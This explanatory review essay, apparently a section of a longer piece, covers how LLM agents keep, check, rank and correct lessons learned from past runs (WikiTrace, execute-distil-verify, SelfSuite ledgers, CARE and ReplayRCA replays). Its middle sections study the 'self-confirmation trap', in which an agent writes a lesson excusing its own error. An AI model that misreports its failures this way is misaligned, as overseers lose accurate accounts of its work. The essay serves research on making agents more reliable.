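A link to the record, a judge and a delete command are each insufficient alone, as the office agent's note that the document site rejects names with brackets shows. With only a link, an agent that opens the record can see that the file's size changed along with its name, but it has to think of looking, and the note stays in the store for the next session. With only a judge, a second model might reject the note at once, or it might find brackets a likely cause and approve it, leaving later sessions with no link to the failed uploads. With only a delete command, the agent can remove any note but has no grounds for choosing this one.

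The survey *Always-On Agents*, which covers 435 works, distinguishes between where a stored item came from, whether an agent can change it, and whether anyone can undo its effects. It finds that research focuses more on storing and retrieving items than on correcting or withdrawing them.

### Links to the evidence

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe WikiTrace, a memory with three linked layers. A model reads each past attempt and its verdict, then writes a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed and up to three short "insights". Each insight links to that summary and to the raw episode. On a new task:

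1. The agent receives all the insights, each with its scope and the outcome of the run behind it, and a list of the three most similar past runs.
2. The prompt tells it to open the source run if an insight lacks a detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another insight, and to look again whenever an action fails.
3. The agent searches the stored files for the fact it needs, such as the format of a command, and then acts.

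The prompt also warns that the model had to guess the cause of each failure and that the guess is often wrong.

The record of past runs often contains evidence against a lesson. In one ALFWorld test, a memory built with ExpeL's method included the rule that a lamp task ends when the object is at the lit lamp, either on the surface or in the agent's hand. An agent that had to look at a vase turned on the lamp and declared the task done with the vase still on the desk, when it should have picked the vase up. In one of the runs that produced the rule, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

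The published example of a revised insight comes from PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks. An insight from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another insight recommended. The WikiTrace agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same insights but no access to the runs followed the incorrect insight and failed.

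WikiTrace averaged 90.2 points over eight test sets with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 79.5 for no memory, 80.3 to 81.7 for three older designs, and 87.0 for the same insights without links. It had the best average on every set. Of the tasks it usually solved without memory, the agent failed 4.5% with WikiTrace, 6.5% with the insights alone, and 9.7% when run again without memory. Neither memory, then, seems to have caused many failures on tasks that the agent could reliably do.

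The links explain at most part of the 3.2-point lead over unlinked insights. In the three text-based simulations, even WikiTrace agents that never opened an old run scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the comparison agents. The comparison agents hadn't received the warning about guessed causes, and for most insights they couldn't see whether the source run had succeeded. The warning and the labels alone may have made the WikiTrace agents more selective, since those that opened nothing reported using 19% to 28% fewer insights. Runs in which the agent opened a source had a lead 1.6 to 4.7 points larger, though the agent chose when to look.

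Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a link "does not verify the insight". The record of the contract upload fits two explanations, and rereading it won't show which is correct. WikiTrace also never edits or deletes an insight. The PlanCraft agent revised the advice only for its own task, so the next agent will receive the same wrong insight and have to rediscover the mistake.

### Review by other models

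In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to keep wrong lessons out of memory. They focus mainly on what they call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error and then reflects on it by writing a lesson that endorses or excuses it. An accurate note about a failure doesn't count as a trap, and neither does a mistake that first appears while the model is writing the lesson.

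One example is a task whose rules forbid paying for a changed reservation with a travel certificate. An agent tries to pay that way and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it performed the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so the lesson still includes the forbidden payment.

Their method, execute-distil-verify, divides the work among three models:

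1. Execute: two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. Distil: a third model compares the four trajectories with the task's rules and the tool results, and writes one to three lessons.
3. Verify: the two models that attempted the task review each lesson separately, and the program stores it only if both approve.

Human annotators looked for the trap in lessons from retail customer-service tasks, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They found it in 5% of the lessons from execute-distil-verify, 11% of those from a version of ReasoningBank that also compares four attempts, and 22% of those from an agent reflecting alone on a single attempt. The paper doesn't give the number of lessons, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be due to chance.

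Another test applied different approval rules to the same set of proposed lessons, which people had marked as right or wrong.

| Rule | Right lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected | Share of kept lessons that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer A approves | 90% | 60% | 90.0% |
| Reviewer B approves | 88% | 68% | 91.7% |
| Both approve | 82% | 88% | 96.5% |

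These percentages fit a set of 100 right and 25 wrong lessons. Of the 25 wrong lessons, A let through 10, B let through 8, and both let through 3. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be expected to let through about 3 (25 × 10/25 × 8/25 = 3.2). So A and B erred independently, which the judges in the experiments by Asadolahi and colleagues mostly did not. This may be because A and B could check lessons against the task's rules and four trajectories, whereas the other judges had to recall obscure facts from memory.

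The writer and both reviewers could easily share a mistake on a task like the contract upload. Suppose that all four attempts end with a smaller file and a plainer name, and that models tend to suspect brackets. The writer and reviewers would then agree on the wrong cause, and their unanimous vote would add no evidence for the lesson. Zhu and colleagues warn that different models may share errors and that reviewers who attempted the task may keep their own misconceptions. Nobody reruns the task to test a lesson. The review prompt also puts the official rules and the lessons retrieved from memory in the same field, so a reviewer could mistake an old, wrong lesson for a rule.

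Reviewing the lessons by vote added little to performance. On retail tasks that the models had also used to write lessons, success was 82.2% without memory, 87.1% with unreviewed lessons and 88.6% with reviewed ones. On new tasks, the method raised average success across three kinds of customer service from 76.4% to 85.1%.

### When the reviewer disagrees with the agent

Requiring both reviewers to approve gives each of them a veto. Agolli argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) that a reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor reason for giving it a veto. A veto changes the outcome only when the reviewer rejects something the agent would otherwise keep, and the reviewer may be much less accurate in those cases than in general.

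In Agolli's invented example, each of an agent's 1,000 conclusions carries a warning that its reasoning is probably bad. The warning is correct for 900 of them. The agent keeps a conclusion when it detects an internal signal that tends to be present when its reasoning was sound. The reviewer can't see this signal but has a different, partial check.

| Agent | Reviewer | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
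|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | approves | 38 | 1 |
| keeps | rejects | 57 | 44 |
| drops | approves | 2 | 19 |
| drops | rejects | 3 | 836 |

The reviewer is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases (38 + 44 + 2 + 836), only 20 more than a reviewer that rejected everything. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion and the reviewer rejects it, and the reviewer is wrong in 57 of them. If keeping a sound conclusion earns one point and keeping an unsound one loses one, the agent scores 95 − 45 = 50 by itself and 38 − 1 = 37 under the veto.

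The reviewer's objections are still useful. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the reviewer disputes are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves. If a check takes little effort, disputed conclusions are worth checking before they are reported. Agolli concludes that criticism is a reason to recheck a conclusion, and that a reviewer should be able to force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that its vetoes improve the result in disputed cases.

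All this depends on the agent having a good signal that the reviewer lacks. An agent that kept every conclusion would score −800, far worse than if it deferred. Agolli says no study has yet established this combination in a current model. There is some evidence for parts of it. In one cited experiment, a classifier that read a model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for asking the model, where 0.5 is chance.

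The approval figures from Zhu and colleagues show a real case of the same pattern, although both parties there are reviewers. The two reviewers, A and B, each judged 105 of the 125 lessons correctly, or 84%. But B rejected 15 lessons that A had approved, and 8 of those lessons were right. A rejected 11 that B had approved, and 6 of those were right. So each reviewer was wrong in slightly more than half of the cases where it alone rejected a lesson. Requiring B's approval as well as A's removes 7 more wrong lessons but also 8 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong lesson does more harm than a right one does good.

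Agolli's argument also applies to a reflection that contradicts the record, though Agolli doesn't discuss stored lessons. An example is a note that a tool is unreliable, written after one failure in a long and mostly successful log. The reflection is a reason to test the tool again, and the program shouldn't let it replace the log or delete an older note in the tool's favour. But the record shouldn't always take priority, because it can include a false verdict, as when WebArena's checker rejected "$0.00". To decide which to trust, a developer would need to know how often each was right in past disagreements.

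### Ledgers of success and failure

Once a lesson is in use, a program can track whether tasks succeed after agents read it. SelfSuite, a system described in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), keeps three counts for each lesson: uses, helps and hurts. When the program retrieves a lesson, it adds a help if the task then succeeds and a hurt if it fails. It gives less weight to lessons with a persistently bad record and may delete them. These counts depend on the result of the task, whereas ACE's depend on a model's rating of each bullet point.

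The agent is still grading itself, because its own model designs one to three judges from the public rules of its workplace and then acts as each of them. The judges check the state of the world after each attempt, such as the order in the shop's database, which makes them harder to mislead with a confident report. Without adjustment, they were extremely strict, passing only 6% of airline tasks although the agent succeeded at 66%. A ledger based on these verdicts would record harm against nearly every airline lesson, good or bad.

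In a comparison with five repeats, SelfSuite succeeded on 89.5% of tasks and the plain agent on 81.7%. Most of the gain came from letting the agent try again when the judges rejected its first attempt, since removing the second attempt lowered the success rate by 7.8 points. Removing the memory lowered the rate by 6.4 points on average, but raised it in two repeats and lowered it sharply in three. None of the reported variants removed only the ledger, so there is no direct evidence that the ledger's counting helped.

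A ledger of helps and hurts can also rank lessons wrongly, because the counts depend on how hard the tasks are. Suppose a customer-service agent retrieves the lesson "Greet the customer by name" for 50 easy tasks, which succeed 90% of the time with or without it. The ledger will show about 45 helps and 5 hurts. Another lesson raises success on hard tasks from 40% to 60%, and after 50 uses it will have about 30 helps and 20 hurts. A program that ranks lessons by these counts will put the greeting lesson first, although only the other lesson improves the agent's success rate.

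*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* gives a real example of the same difficulty. A robot tightened a nut in 14 of 20 tests, and in all 20, more than half of its movements passed close to coordinates stored in memory. A ledger would record 14 helps and 6 hurts for the stored recipe, but without tests in which the robot didn't use the recipe, nobody can tell whether it raised or lowered the success rate.

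One way to test a stored lesson is to leave it out at random on some of the tasks that would normally retrieve it, and compare the results. This measures usefulness as Yang and colleagues define it, but to have a good chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 60%, an agent needs roughly 100 tasks with the lesson and 100 without. That may be practical for a service with thousands of similar requests a week, but not for an agent that uploads one contract a month.

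A ledger can't show the avoidance trap either. If a note steers the agent to the worse of two tools and that tool usually works, the counts will look acceptable because there are no runs of the better tool to compare them with.

Deleting a bad lesson isn't always the best response. Zhu and colleagues selected new retail tasks for which the program had retrieved a confirmed self-confirmation trap. They ran the agent 60 times with the original lesson, 60 without it, and 60 with a corrected version.

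| Lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The paper doesn't report how many different tasks these runs covered, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. It makes sense that correction did best, because the agent still made the same error in 30% of runs when it had no advice. But writing a correction requires knowing the right answer, which a ledger can't supply. Execute-distil-verify doesn't make such corrections because its memory stays fixed after the initial review.

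### Replaying a failure before learning from it

A more direct way to check a diagnosis is to run the failed task again with one thing changed. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service agent for food delivery that learns from its own failures. An external model first confirms that a conversation went wrong. Where feasible, the system then replays the case, varying the agent's model, written instructions and tools one at a time. If the fault lies in a tool, engineers repair the tool and the agent learns nothing from that case. If the system can't isolate the cause, the case keeps the label "unknown" or lists several causes. Without this step, an agent could learn to work around a broken tool and keep doing so after engineers had fixed it.

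When the agent was at fault, another model writes a replacement for its first wrong decision. The replacement may use only what the agent could have known at the time. In one example, a tool had reported only that an order was "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The replacement can drop that claim, but it can't insert an order status that arrived later. The same rule would be sensible for written lessons, because a model that knows how a task ended can easily write advice that depends on information the next agent won't have.

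CARE changes the model's weights instead of storing lessons as text. Over five rounds of training, confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97% of conversations in its inspection test. The whole system produced this drop, including the inspections, repairs and training method, so the result doesn't show how much the replays contributed.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replay to grade a model's diagnosis of a failed run. The model reads the record of the run, names the step where a different action would have made the run succeed, and specifies that action. The program restores the environment to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the agent continue alone. It repeats this several times, and the model's score is the share of replays in which the agent completes the task.

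Replaying the task with the proposed action is a much better test than asking another model whether the diagnosis sounds right, but it tests the action more than the explanation. If the contract failed to upload because the file was too large, a model could wrongly blame the brackets in its name and propose uploading a smaller copy with a plain name. Every replay would succeed, so the wrong diagnosis would pass. To test the explanation, the program would have to change only the name or only the size. It should also replay the original action several times. If the agent succeeds in 6 of 10 replays with the new action and 5 of 10 with the old one, the change probably made little difference.

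Many tasks don't allow any of this. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, the program rebuilds an earlier state by resetting the machine and repeating the saved actions. Small differences in the timing of the interface can make the replay diverge from the original run. The researchers allowed up to three tries and excluded the cases that still failed, which left 83. This is reasonable for an experiment, but an agent at work also has to learn from the cases that won't replay. After emailing an angry customer, it can't go back and test whether a different opening would have helped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found that even a restored state that looks identical may not behave the same way.

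An agent that can't replay a failure can still store an accurate note. The office agent could record how each upload ended and add that nobody has tested whether the file's size or its name mattered. The next time it has a small file with brackets in the name, it can test this by uploading the file unchanged.
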